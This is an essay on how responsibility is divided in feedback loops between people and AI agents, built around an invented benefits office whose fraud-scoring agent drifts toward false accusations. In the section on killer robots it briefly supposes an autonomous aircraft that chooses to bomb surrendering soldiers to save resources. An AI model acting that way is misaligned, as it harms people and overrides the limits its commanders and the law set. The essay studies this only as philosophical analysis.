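# Tracing responsibility through feedback loops of humans and AI agents

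## Human–AI feedback loops and the kinds of responsibility

In a feedback loop, a party's actions change the inputs it later receives. A mixed loop includes at least one person and at least one AI agent, which is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as calling tools or changing records, rather than only answering questions. The person acts on what the agent produces, the agent adjusts to what the person did, and the cycle repeats. If the loop ends in harm, the person can point to the agent's output, the agent's makers can point to the person's decisions, and both may be telling the truth. Whether anyone is responsible depends partly on the facts of the loop and partly on what "responsible" means.

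In an invented benefits office, an AI agent reads each claim, pulls the claimant's records and gives the claim a fraud score. High-scoring claims go to a caseworker, who either clears the claim or confirms the suspicion. If the caseworker confirms it, the office stops payment and sends the claimant an accusation of fraud. A manager sets each caseworker a daily quota of flagged claims to close, and both cleared and confirmed claims count. An outside vendor maintains the agent and updates it every month using the cases that caseworkers confirmed.

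Now suppose the agent initially gives slightly high scores to people whose earnings vary from week to week. In January it flags a cleaner with three employers. The file is disorganized and the caseworker has a target to meet, so the caseworker confirms the flag. The vendor's next update uses the cleaner's case and others like it as examples of fraud. Similar claims now score higher, so more of them reach the caseworker, who has already confirmed many and finds the pattern familiar. After a year the office has accused many honest claimants, though no single decision looks outrageous.

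Real governments have done comparable damage. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a Dutch system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud that disproportionately targeted low-income families and minorities, leading to wrongful accusations and devastating financial consequences. It also cites Australia's "robodebt" system, which miscalculated social security overpayments and pursued vulnerable people for the money. Baumann lists both as examples of algorithmic discrimination, not of feedback loops like the one in the invented office.

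### What makes a process a loop

Influence in the office would run only from vendor to agent to caseworker to claimant if the vendor had never changed the agent after building it and nothing the caseworker did had affected the agent or the vendor. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this one-way arrangement from a feedback loop using dynamical systems theory, the branch of applied mathematics that studies how interconnected systems behave over time. In a series connection, the output of one part is the input of the next, and the whole is an open-loop system, whereas in a feedback connection the output returns as an input to one or more of the system's own parts.

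A system can keep learning without being part of a feedback loop. Suppose the office investigated a random sample of claims each month, using investigators who never saw the scores, and the vendor updated the agent from that sample alone. The agent would keep changing, but its earlier scores would not affect which cases it learned from or what the investigators found. Pagan and colleagues classify this kind of retraining, where the data arrives regardless of the system's decisions, as an open-loop system with memory. The retraining loop in the benefits office therefore exists because some identifiable person at the vendor or the agency chose where the agent's examples come from.

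A single reviewed decision is not a loop either, even though it involves both a person and an AI agent. The caseworker reads a score, checks the file and decides, and the decision does not affect later scores. An inquiry into a wrongful accusation would have to ask whether the score was reasonable given the data and whether the check was adequate, but it could consider these questions separately. In a loop it could not, because the score the caseworker sees in September is partly a product of what the caseworker confirmed in March. A caseworker who treats that score as an independent second opinion is, to some extent, counting the same opinion twice.

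Mixed loops differ in what each cycle changes and how long it takes, and the benefits office has three kinds running at once. The quickest is revision within one task. The agent drafts a summary of a claim, the caseworker asks for more about possible undeclared income, and the agent rewrites. The finished file then points towards fraud in a way that neither the first draft nor the request did alone. Nothing from this exchange need persist after the file closes. Retraining the agent on people's decisions takes weeks or months, and it changes the agent for every caseworker in the office, including those who would have cleared the cleaner. The slowest kind is gradual change in people's own judgement. After hundreds of flagged claims, the caseworker may have come to see irregular earnings as suspicious, a change that isn't recorded in any log.

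Revision loops are already common in software development. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generates 75 percent of new code at Google, up from 25 percent in October 2024 and 50 percent by fall 2025, and that human developers then review it. Review alone makes this a reviewed decision, but it becomes a loop whenever a developer sends code back and the AI system rewrites it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report on the model of that name, finds that humans also remain involved in the more advanced work of AI research and development, even as some components of it are becoming automated.

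Pagan and colleagues classify feedback loops more finely for systems that use machine learning (ML) to make decisions about people. They follow a decision from when a person enters the system to when the result returns as training data, and sort loops by which part of that path the decision changes. All of these types could occur in the benefits office.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example in Pagan and colleagues | In the benefits office |
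|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward to be judged | Non-native speakers give up on a speech recogniser that works badly for them | Honest people who fear an accusation stop claiming |
| Individual | What the person is actually like | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions | A claimant who loses payments takes undeclared cash work |
| Feature | What the records show about the person | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | An old investigation stays on file and raises the next score |
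| ML model | Which cases train or test the model | A lender sees repayment only from people who got loans | The vendor gets examples only from confirmed cases |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone observes it | A higher interest rate makes default more likely | A high score makes a finding of fraud more likely |

The last two rows together account for most of the harm in the office. A lender eventually finds out whether a borrower paid, but the benefits office has no independent fact to check against, because it records as fraud whatever the caseworker confirms. If the score influences the caseworker's confirmation and that confirmation then trains the agent, an error can persist indefinitely with nothing to correct it.

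None of the five types covers changes in the caseworker's own judgement. Pagan and colleagues trace how decisions affect the people judged, the data and the model, but they treat the decision-maker's way of deciding as fixed. They say that others can extend the classification, and it must be extended to cover mixed loops.

Feedback loops can correct errors as well as create imbalances. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that recommends a video to 1,000 users in two groups. In one run, the platform initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and feedback from users' clicks gradually removed the error. In another, users who got no recommendation left, newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger, and one group shrank from 504 members to 89 over 10,000 steps. That group was not under-represented at the start, so the loop created the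 imbalance rather than amplifying an existing one. This is only a toy model, and the group that shrank did begin with less interest in the video (0.3 on average, against 0.7). Still, an investigator looking for the party that introduced the imbalance would not find one.

### Ways of being responsible

People who disagree about whether the caseworker was responsible for the accusation against the cleaner often mean different things by "responsible". *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, separates its causal, role, legal and moral senses. Accountability, as the term is used in public administration, needs to be treated separately from these four.

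*Causal contribution* is the difference a party's action made to an outcome, whether or not the party was at fault. Porter and colleagues use a yes-or-no version. An actor need only be *a* cause, not the main one, which means that its action was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. The caseworker meets this test because the high score, the confirmation and the office's rule of accusing upon confirmation were jointly enough to produce the accusation, and without the confirmation the other two would not have been. The agent's score meets it for the same reason. Saying how much each contributed is much harder, particularly when some fraction of every error feeds into the next cycle.

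*Blame* is moral responsibility for a wrong, and it requires more than causal contribution. If someone had falsified the cleaner's records before they reached the caseworker, the confirmation would still have helped cause the accusation, but we would hardly blame the caseworker.

*Accountability* is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The caseworker owes an explanation to the manager, and perhaps to a tribunal if the cleaner appeals. The caseworker must be able to give reasons for correct accusations as well as mistaken ones. Saying that the score was high is a partial explanation, but a tribunal might reasonably ask what the caseworker did besides reading the score. Porter and colleagues use "accountability" to mean deserving resentment, punishment or a demand for apology, which is much closer to blame.

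*Liability* is the legal duty to bear the cost of a harm. Porter and colleagues explain that, under negligence law in common-law countries, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. The careless confirmation might meet these conditions if local law recognises such a duty towards benefit claimants. But parties whom nobody blames can also be liable. An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong under vicarious liability, and strict product liability can make a producer pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof of carelessness. The cleaner might therefore recover money from the agency even if it remains unsettled who is to blame.

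*Forward-looking responsibility* is a duty, fixed in advance, to see that something goes well. It corresponds to what Porter and colleagues call role-responsibility. The caseworker's duty is to check each flagged claim properly before confirming it. Porter and colleagues propose that such a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Suppose a proper check of a messy file takes forty minutes and the clearance target allows six. Then the duty is not achievable, and it conflicts with the target. The caseworker did fail to check, but the manager had made it impossible to both check properly and meet the target. A person is to blame only if they fell short of such a duty when they could have done better.

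In the framework of Porter and colleagues, an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot bear moral or legal duties, be liable or be morally responsible. No legal system treats AI systems as legal persons, and most philosophers deny that they are moral agents. Porter and colleagues base their own case on the argument that these systems do not act voluntarily, since they cannot choose to act otherwise. Institutions, by contrast, are legal persons and, on the prevailing view, moral agents as well. If an investigator found that the agent's scores accounted for most of the benefits office's wrongful accusations, the agent could not bear a matching share of the blame. That share would have to go to the caseworker, the manager, the vendor or the agency, or to nobody.

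### Conditions for blame

Porter and colleagues give a version of the usual conditions for blame, which go back to Aristotle. The party must have been a cause of the outcome. It must have had control, meaning it could practically have chosen not to be a cause, for instance because it was not under duress. It must also have had knowledge, meaning it did not act in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. If all three conditions hold, the outcome was the party's own doing, and the party is to blame if it also fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. All three are harder to establish in a feedback loop that mixes humans and AI agents.

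Causal contribution is hard to attribute to one party because each party's behaviour is partly an effect of the other's. After an accusation in December, the caseworker can truthfully say that they would have cleared the claim if the score had been lower. The vendor can truthfully say that the score would have been lower if caseworkers had cleared more claims in the spring. Responsibility is also hard to divide among the caseworkers, since the agent's drift came from the whole office's confirmations and removing any one of them would have changed almost nothing. This is a version of the problem of many hands.

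Each party sees only part of the loop. The caseworker sees a claim and a score, but not how far the score reflects past confirmations. The vendor receives the confirmations but not the circumstances in which caseworkers made them, so it cannot tell a careful finding from one made in six minutes. The manager sees how many claims were closed. The evidence that might alert someone also tends to go missing. Pagan and colleagues point out that once the speakers whom a speech recognition model serves badly stop using it, the model receives data only from those it serves well, and the failure becomes hard to detect. Likewise, the vendor's updates leave out the claims that caseworkers cleared, which are the cases that would teach the agent what an honest claimant with irregular earnings looks like.

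The caseworker controls each decision, at least on paper, but has almost no control over the agent. A caseworker who clears every doubtful claim for a month removes only a few examples from an update that draws on the whole office. The vendor and the manager could change the loop, by altering where the examples come from or by relaxing the target, but neither ever accused a claimant. If we require a single party to meet every condition for responsibility for the same accusation, we may find no such party. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

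A feedback loop does not automatically excuse everyone in it. The knowledge condition covers only what a party could reasonably have foreseen. For the vendor, that means foreseeing that an agent updated only from confirmed cases might reproduce the errors in them, not foreseeing the cleaner's case in particular. Researchers had described loops of this general kind years earlier; Pagan and colleagues use hiring, lending and predictive policing as typical examples. The caseworker's position also changes over the year. In January, a phone call to one of the cleaner's employers might have cleared up the messy file, and blaming the caseworker for not making it is no more puzzling than blaming someone for any other hurried decision, with the usual allowance for the target. Blame for the December accusations is harder to assign, because by then the events of January had shaped the score, the vendor's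 data and the caseworker's own sense of what fraud looks like.

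## The problem of many hands

Governments and companies faced this problem long before AI agents existed. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named it in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), an essay he later reprinted as *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004). Thompson wrote that so many officials have a hand in what a government does that working out which of them bear moral responsibility for the results is hard in theory as well as in practice.

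Thompson rejected the two usual responses. One places responsibility on whoever stands highest in the chain of authority, which in the benefits office would be the head of the agency. But a leader who "takes responsibility" usually suffers little for it, as Thompson observed in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), and the gesture tends to end the search for others who were responsible. The other response holds only the organization responsible. A caseworker who protested against the clearance target is then as blameworthy as the manager who set it, or neither is blamed.

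Thompson, who named the problem, proposed that we keep looking for personal responsibility. On his account, officials are responsible for an outcome to the extent that they caused it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. These conditions are close to the ones Porter and colleagues use for blame. Officials can offer excuses under each condition, and Thompson asked when an excuse removes responsibility and when it only reduces it. A caseworker who says that a colleague would have confirmed the claim anyway denies that the confirmation made a difference. One who says that nobody explained where the agent's examples came from pleads ignorance, and one who points to the target claims something close to compulsion. Thompson thought that we can hold officials personally responsible more often than the usual responses suggest.

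In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the argument to computing, where groups and companies produce most software. She pointed to the deaths and injuries at six sites that used the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she took blame to require both causation and fault, and she counted many hands as one of four barriers to accountability because they make it hard to see who caused the harm. The second is talk of "bugs". A vendor that describes the inflated scores as the kind of error all software has is denying that anyone was at fault. The third is blaming the computer, which cannot answer for its conduct, instead of people who can. The fourth is ownership without liability, as when terms of service let a vendor own the agent but disclaim responsibility for the damage it does. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer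 and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits all four for machine learning. All four could arise in the benefits office, and reducing the number of people involved would remove only the first.

In a 2015 book, Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart defined the problem more strictly. According to their definition, quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, the problem occurs when we can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any individual responsible for it. A better inquiry might overcome the difficulty Thompson described, but this mismatch would remain even after a perfect inquiry.

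They also distinguish five meanings of responsibility and define a version of the problem for each. In the benefits office, the problem arises for blame, but not for liability if the agency is liable to the cleaner. The "collective" can be an organization or what they call an occasional collection, meaning people with no shared aim whom we could still reasonably expect to get together to prevent a harm. The caseworkers and the vendor's engineers may be an occasional collection, because somebody could have arranged for them to compare notes even though they have never met.

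### The argument and its premises

As a case for blaming nobody for the year of wrongful accusations, the problem comes to this:

1. Many people contributed to the harm.
2. None of them, taken alone, meets the conditions for blame for it.
3. Somebody is to blame for a harm only if some individual, taken alone, meets those conditions.

It follows that nobody is to blame. The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to resist the conclusion has to reject a premise.

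Few people would contest the first premise, but its truth depends on what counts as contributing. Suppose that 500 mistaken confirmations are enough to tilt the agent's scores and that the caseworkers supplied 800, with no caseworker supplying more than twenty. Without any one caseworker's confirmations, at least 780 would remain, which is still enough to produce the tilt. If contributing means making a difference by oneself, no caseworker contributed to the tilt. That cannot be right, because caseworkers supplied every example that produced it. The test that Porter and colleagues use avoids this result, because any 500 of the confirmations form a set large enough to produce the tilt, and each confirmation is necessary to some such set. The premise is then true, but the test sets a low bar for contributing, because a caseworker with one careless confirmation counts as a contributor alongside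 one with twenty.

Most of the dispute concerns the second premise, and Thompson gives two reasons to doubt it. First, whether we find anyone responsible for an outcome depends on how we describe it. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental harm of a massive oil spill, but we may well find the people who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Likewise, nobody in the benefits office caused a year of false accusations alone, but one manager set the target, somebody decided that the agent would learn only from confirmed cases, and one caseworker did not ring the cleaner's employer. Second, ignorance excuses officials less than they suppose, because some patterns of fault are so common in organizations that any competent official should expect them. A manager who allows six minutes for a forty-minute check should expect some caseworker to skip it, even without knowing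 which one.

Sometimes the premise looks true only because the people running an inquiry chose not to test it. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately assigned no individual blame. Thompson points out that its report described management failures in phrases such as "information was not shared", which leave out who failed to share it. Someone redesigning the agencies could not tell from such phrases which posts to change. One of the co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 also avoided assigning specific blame, but it traced the blowout to a series of identifiable mistakes.

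But narrowing the description changes what we are assigning blame for. After we blame the manager for the target and the vendor's staff for the choice of examples, we can still ask who is to blame for the year as a whole. Thompson concedes that even after we have assigned all the blame we can, the enormity of a harm may exceed everything the individuals did. So the second premise may be true of the whole harm even if it is false of each decision behind it.

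A case in *Being implicated*, a philosophical paper on guilt and indignation over outcomes, suggests when blame for a small part can extend to the whole. A large group pours a boat-paint solvent into a lake because a normally reliable source said it was non-toxic. Adam pours in the same solvent knowing that it contains a toxin, and the fish die. The others' solvent was enough to kill the fish many times over, while Adam's alone would have been harmless. Adam seems a fitting target for indignation over his recklessness but not over the dead fish. If everyone had been reckless, indignation at him over the dead fish would seem fitting too, because each person's bad conduct would then be part of the explanation for their deaths.

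On this view, it matters whether the other caseworkers in the benefits office were careless too. If they checked properly but false records misled them, a single careless caseworker is to blame only for carelessness. If caseworkers generally skipped the check, each one who did is implicated in the whole year's harm. It is odd that what a caseworker is to blame for should depend on what colleagues in another room did, but the view explains why "everybody was doing it" is a poor excuse.

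The second premise has more support when there are many decisions to review. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) concerns software teams in which AI agents write code changes, automated checks test selected properties and human reviewers give formal approval. When reviewers' time is fixed, they can end up approving changes they do not understand, and adding more automated checks makes this problem worse. The paper proposes that organizations either redesign who decides what or assign responsibility for whole batches or systems instead of single decisions. A caseworker's signature on the fortieth file of the day similarly shows that they approved it but is little evidence of what they knew. However, whoever kept sending more flags to the same number of caseworkers could have worked out what would happen to the checks, so it does not follow that nobody had the knowledge.

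### Whether a group can be to blame

The third premise rules out blaming a group over and above its members. One reason to reject it is the way groups make decisions. Suppose the agency had asked a panel of three to decide whether the vendor should update the agent every month from confirmed cases. The panel's rules require it to approve the plan if three conditions hold, and to reject it otherwise: the caseworkers' findings are accurate, fraud changes fast enough to need monthly updates, and the vendor could catch a bad update in time. The chair puts each condition to a vote.

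| | Findings accurate? | Monthly updates needed? | Bad updates catchable? | Approve the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Panel | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes, under the rule |

Every member thinks the panel should reject the plan, yet the panel approves it. If the chair had asked only the final question, the plan would have lost by three votes to none. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and it can arise even when everyone votes honestly and reasons correctly.

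Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no method of combining members' judgements that meets a few natural conditions can always avoid inconsistency. A group that wants a consistent policy must therefore sometimes adopt a position its members do not hold. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that an organized group can in this way have judgements and goals of its own and act on them. Such a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form a judgement about the options, and has enough control to act on that judgement. The agency appears to meet these conditions, so it could be held responsible for its decision even though every panel member opposed it.

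In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) object that such conclusions are too hasty. They are answering both Thompson and Pettit, who had written of a "problem of no hands", where a collective is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. The panel example partly supports their objection. The table shows that no member *endorsed* the plan, but this is not enough to show that no member is to blame for it. The members knew the rule before they voted and could see the tally afterwards. Any of them could have asked the others whether they really wanted what they had just approved, so a member who kept silent bears some responsibility.

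According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, philosophers also disagree about whether groups must meet the same stringent conditions as individuals to be responsible, with intention a main point of controversy. A sceptic might say that the panel intended nothing and that three people merely followed a procedure. Thompson adds a practical objection that when we hold an organization responsible, individual members still suffer many of the consequences, including those who did nothing wrong. He accepts legal and financial sanctions against organizations, as long as they are not the only response.

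If the agency can be a responsible agent, it is an unusual one, because an AI agent does some of its work. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox asks whether groups with human and AI members can be culpable. He starts from Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk. Many individuals did wrong, but each one's culpability may be very small, and in his view only the group is fully culpable for the catastrophe. We generally think an agent is culpable only if it has some grasp of moral matters. An organization made up of people gets that grasp from its members, and one that also includes AI agents can still get it from the humans. But Storrs-Fox argues that the group must also be able to apply this grasp to the particular action, which it can do only if humans play an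 appropriate part in bringing the action about.

Storrs-Fox argues that the human members may not form a smaller group that could be blamed. A company's left-handed employees, for example, are not an agent of their own, because as a group they have no goals and perform no actions apart from the rest. Replacing every right-handed employee with an AI agent would not make the left-handed employees an agent.

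The benefits office seems to do well by his standard, since a person confirms every accusation. But six minutes with a disorganized file is probably not enough for anyone to bring moral understanding to bear on it, and perhaps nobody considers the monthly update in moral terms. The agency might then be culpable for the clearance target, which its human managers chose, but not for the drift in the scores. The outside vendor also complicates matters, because the agent could belong to the agency's group, the vendor's or both. Storrs-Fox would often require AI agents, as far as possible, to act only as members of mixed groups, but this would help a claimant only if someone specified which group the agent belonged to.

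### Whether the shares must sum to one

Thompson and Storrs-Fox both say that individuals' responsibility can fall short of the harm. This wording suggests that each harm comes with a fixed amount of responsibility to divide among the people involved, in shares that sum to one.

Imagine two people who push a parked car off a cliff together. Suppose first that the car is light and each pushes hard enough to send it over alone. If only one of them had come, that person would have been fully responsible for the loss. A second person's help can hardly halve that responsibility, because the first still pushed just as hard, with the same knowledge and intention. Each is therefore fully responsible, and if we add their responsibility together, the total is twice that of one person acting alone.

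Opinions differ on how responsible each person is if the car is too heavy for one to push alone. *Who Is Responsible* sets out the view that each is as responsible as someone who acts alone. Each pusher relies on the other much as someone firing a gun relies on its mechanism, and this view treats the other person's push as part of the background in the same way. The reply is that a push, unlike gravity or the absence of a fence, is a cause in its own right, so each pusher only partly caused the fall and is less responsible than a lone pusher would have been.

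Even on this reply, the total amount of responsibility is not fixed. Suppose the second pusher had good reason to believe they were moving the car out of danger, and so is not to blame. The first pusher did the same thing as before and is no more responsible for it, so if they were half responsible in the original case, they are half responsible now. Nobody bears the other half, and we would be wrong to look for someone who does. The solvent case counts against this, since the innocence of the others there does affect what we can blame Adam for. But Adam's solvent made no difference to the fish, whereas the heavy car needed both pushes.

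If responsibility has no fixed total, the AI agent's part in the accusations leaves no unclaimed share of blame for the caseworker, the manager or the vendor to absorb. Each of them is to blame for as much as their own conduct, knowledge and control support, which may be a great deal or nothing. The argument from shortfall also loses some of its force, because we cannot infer from the size of a harm how much responsibility is still to be assigned. A more modest version of the argument still holds. The claimants may deserve an apology and a reform that no individual can give, and this is a reason to hold the agency responsible however much blame individuals bear.

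Levy (2018), in *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy*, observes that people treat responsibility as if there were a fixed total to divide. He holds that it is not zero-sum, since two assassins can each be fully responsible for one death. Writing about ill health, he argues that holding people responsible for overeating or heavy drinking undermines public support for the measures that would help most. If people reason the same way about the benefits office, every finding against a caseworker will seem to weaken the case against the manager and the vendor, even though it does not.

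Compensation is a separate question from blame. The cleaner lost a definite amount, and the payments that make up for it should add up to that amount. According to Thompson, we can call one official more responsible than another without implying that degrees of fault correspond to shares of compensation. Under the rule of joint and several liability, a court may let the cleaner recover the whole sum from any one wrongdoer, and mathematical rules can divide a joint effect into numerical parts, but neither kind of rule measures how much blame anyone deserves.

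### What a loop adds to a crowd

Little in the argument so far has depended on the feedback loop, and Llorca Albareda (2024), in *Uncovering the Gap*, argues that little depends on AI either. The responsibility gap that people attribute to new AI systems arises because nobody has the required control over them, and he thinks it reduces to one of two older problems. If AI systems are moral agents that can bear responsibility, we should understand them through responsible collective agency. If they are moral agents that cannot bear responsibility, or are not moral agents at all, the gap is the problem of many hands. Porter and colleagues deny that AI systems are moral agents, so on their view the benefits office is a case of many hands. Llorca Albareda accepts that AI brings new things to be responsible for, namely large databases and the criteria used in training, and that its impact is greater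 because the systems are numerous and widespread.

His additions leave out what happens when outputs return as inputs. If the caseworkers had all worked with an agent that never changed, an inquiry could count each one's mistakes separately. In the loop, a careless confirmation in March raises the scores in April, which leads a colleague to confirm a claim in April when they would have cleared a similar one in March. The colleague made the April mistake, but the March caseworker made it more likely. We can hold both responsible for it, since shares of responsibility need not sum to one. But their contributions are no longer independent, because the March caseworker's contribution to the year's harm includes what the colleague went on to do.

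A feedback loop can both lessen and increase a caseworker's blame. Any caseworker who is one of many can plead that their part was small, and one in a loop can add that other people shaped it. But their part also has wider effects in a loop, because it alters scores that later influence other people. The effects of the January confirmations had the most time to spread, though the caseworkers who made them had seen the least evidence that this was happening.

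An inquiry cannot rely on the order of events either, although people often blame whoever started the trouble or whoever had the last chance to stop it. The caseworker who confirmed a single accusation had the last chance to stop it, but nobody holds that position for the whole year of accusations, because each confirmation is also used in the next update. The first contributor is just as hard to identify. A log might show that the agent's slightly high scores came before the first careless confirmation, but those scores may have come from older cases that earlier caseworkers decided, in which case the "first" contributor is only the earliest one on record. On the platform that Pagan and colleagues simulated, no original error caused the imbalance. In a 2026 article on agentic AI, AIhub makes a related complaint about the law, that legal frameworks designed for sequential human decisions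 do not fit the ways in which systems of many agents fail.

*The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), a blog essay by SmarterArticles, reports that a conceptual framework published in the journal *Digital Society* that year describes a "responsibility cascade", in which less moral responsibility remains after each step that AI agents carry out. The image suits a workflow in which one model drafts a plan, another retrieves data and a tool carries out a transaction, with nobody checking in between, but it suits a loop of humans and AI agents less well. If responsibility has no fixed total, it cannot be used up. Instead, people's knowledge and control weaken from step to step, and an organization can restore both by giving somebody the time and information to check. A cascade also runs in one direction, whereas in the benefits office the caseworker at the end of one cycle supplies the examples that begin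 the next.

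## Knowledge and control when people and AI agents shape each other's decisions

Even if one person had built the benefits agent, chosen its examples and set the clearance target, that person might still escape blame, because an AI agent that learns can do things its maker could neither predict nor prevent. Matthias named this problem in 2004 in *The responsibility gap*, and the name is still used.

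Matthias began with ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and an operator who can rely on the specification controls the machine and takes on responsibility for it. Someone who burns down their house with a properly working candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. No manufacturer can write such a specification for a machine that goes on learning after the sale. Matthias imagined an elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and the business loses a lot of money. The argument that nobody is responsible runs roughly like this:

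1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it well enough.
2. Some machines learn while in use, so what they do depends on surroundings that nobody can fully predict or control.
3. So no person is responsible for some of what these machines do.
4. The machines are not responsible either.

Matthias thought we could not avoid the conclusion by giving up the machines, because fixed programs cannot handle tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis.

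The first premise is close to the conditions for blame that Porter and colleagues use. Matthias focused on the second. A neural network stores what it learns as numerical weights, which nobody can read as a list of rules. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Human supervision often fails too, because the machine is faster than its supervisor or has better information. Matthias rejected having an expert check every result from a system that detects lung cancer, because clinics would want the system precisely where they had no expert.

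The argument may still apply to the benefits office, even though the agent there changes only once a month, so the vendor can test each version, and a person checks every accusation. Matthias also observed that as a programmer loses influence over a learning machine, the machine's surroundings gain it. In a mixed loop, those surroundings include the caseworker, but the agent also influences her, so she does not gain all the control that the vendor gives up.

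In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The programmers may not be to blame if they warned the military that this could happen, and if the aircraft learns from experience, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer took a risk by sending the aircraft, as officers do when they fire long-range artillery, but Sparrow thought this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets. The only one left to hold responsible is the machine, which nobody can punish. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

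Sparrow's argument is weaker when applied to the benefits agent. He accepted that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, responsibility stays with whoever decided to use it, and we have no reason to think the benefits agent is more than unpredictable. However, the caseworker is in much the same position as a fighter pilot he also described, who must decide very quickly whether to fire, using a display on which an AI system has already marked each object as friend or foe. If the display is wrong, it is unclear whether we can hold the pilot responsible, even though the pilot made the final decision.

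Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps, and that systems that do not learn can also produce gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | Nobody could reasonably have predicted or prevented a given false accusation |
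| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their conduct to one another | The caseworker cannot tell the cleaner why the score was high |
| Public accountability | A public body's ability to explain itself to a forum that can judge it | The agency cannot explain the vendor's proprietary agent to a tribunal |
| Active responsibility | Enough awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | The vendor's engineers regard wrongful accusations as the agency's business |

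The gaps have different remedies. If the vendor published everything about its agent, the tribunal might get its explanation and still find nobody to blame. Better training for the engineers would help with what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call active responsibility, meaning forward-looking responsibility, but it would not make the scores easier to explain. They also describe how automation moves discretion from officials who meet the public to software engineers and data analysts, whose work few outsiders see.

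### Whether an AI agent can bear blame

Most writers on the responsibility gap accept that present AI systems cannot bear blame. Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) calls them "merely minimal agents", which can form something like beliefs and act on them but are not moral agents. Porter and colleagues base the same conclusion on voluntary choice, while Sparrow bases it on punishment. He argued that docking a robot's wages or destroying it would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse. He doubted that any machine would ever suffer in this way. If one did, we would owe it the concern we owe a human soldier, and there would be no point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

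A few writers disagree. Himmelreich cites Hellström and Burri as suggesting that the weapon itself may be responsible. Tigard (2021) argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that our practices of responsibility are flexible enough to include new technological entities. We often hold people responsible in order to change what they do, and a vendor can change what an agent does by retraining it. But retraining alone does not amount to blame, since we also adjust faulty thermostats.

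### Replies to the argument

Tigard denies that the gap exists. He regards moral responsibility as a dynamic process, so he disagrees both with pessimists who want a moratorium on AI systems and with optimists who want to bridge the gap. His reply is most persuasive when we look at what people do after a harm. A tribunal demands reasons from the agency, which apologises to the cleaner. The vendor suspends its updates, and the caseworker starts phoning employers. People take responsibility at every step without waiting for an inquiry to find someone who foresaw and controlled the accusation. Matthias's first premise looks too strict as an account of this whole practice. It is more plausible as an account of blame, since a flexible practice can be unfair if people blame whoever is easiest to reach.

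Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control but denies that commanders lack it. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if they could give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if they gave it and not otherwise. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon controls the broad outcome that the weapon is in use and bombs some targets or none, but not whether it bombs a particular target. Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

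By the same reasoning, the head of the agency did not control whether the office accused the cleaner but did control whether it ran the risk of accusing honest people. This standard is easy to meet, because the broader outcome includes the possibility that nothing goes wrong. Anyone who starts a risky activity therefore controls an outcome of this sort. Himmelreich suitably limits his conclusion to what he calls answerability, which is close to accountability. He says blame depends on further facts, such as the evidence available to the commander and the duties of the role. In another of his cases, a mountain-rescue commander orders a dangerous rescue in which the climber and a ranger die. The commander must answer for the decision but may not be to blame for it.

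Himmelreich also assumes a hierarchy in which no two people control the same thing. In the benefits office, however, the drift comes from the vendor's choice of examples together with the manager's target. The vendor's choice reliably produces drift only when the manager keeps checks hurried, and the manager's target does so only when the vendor uses confirmed cases alone as examples. But either of them could have prevented the drift on their own, so neither can claim to have lacked control over the risk.

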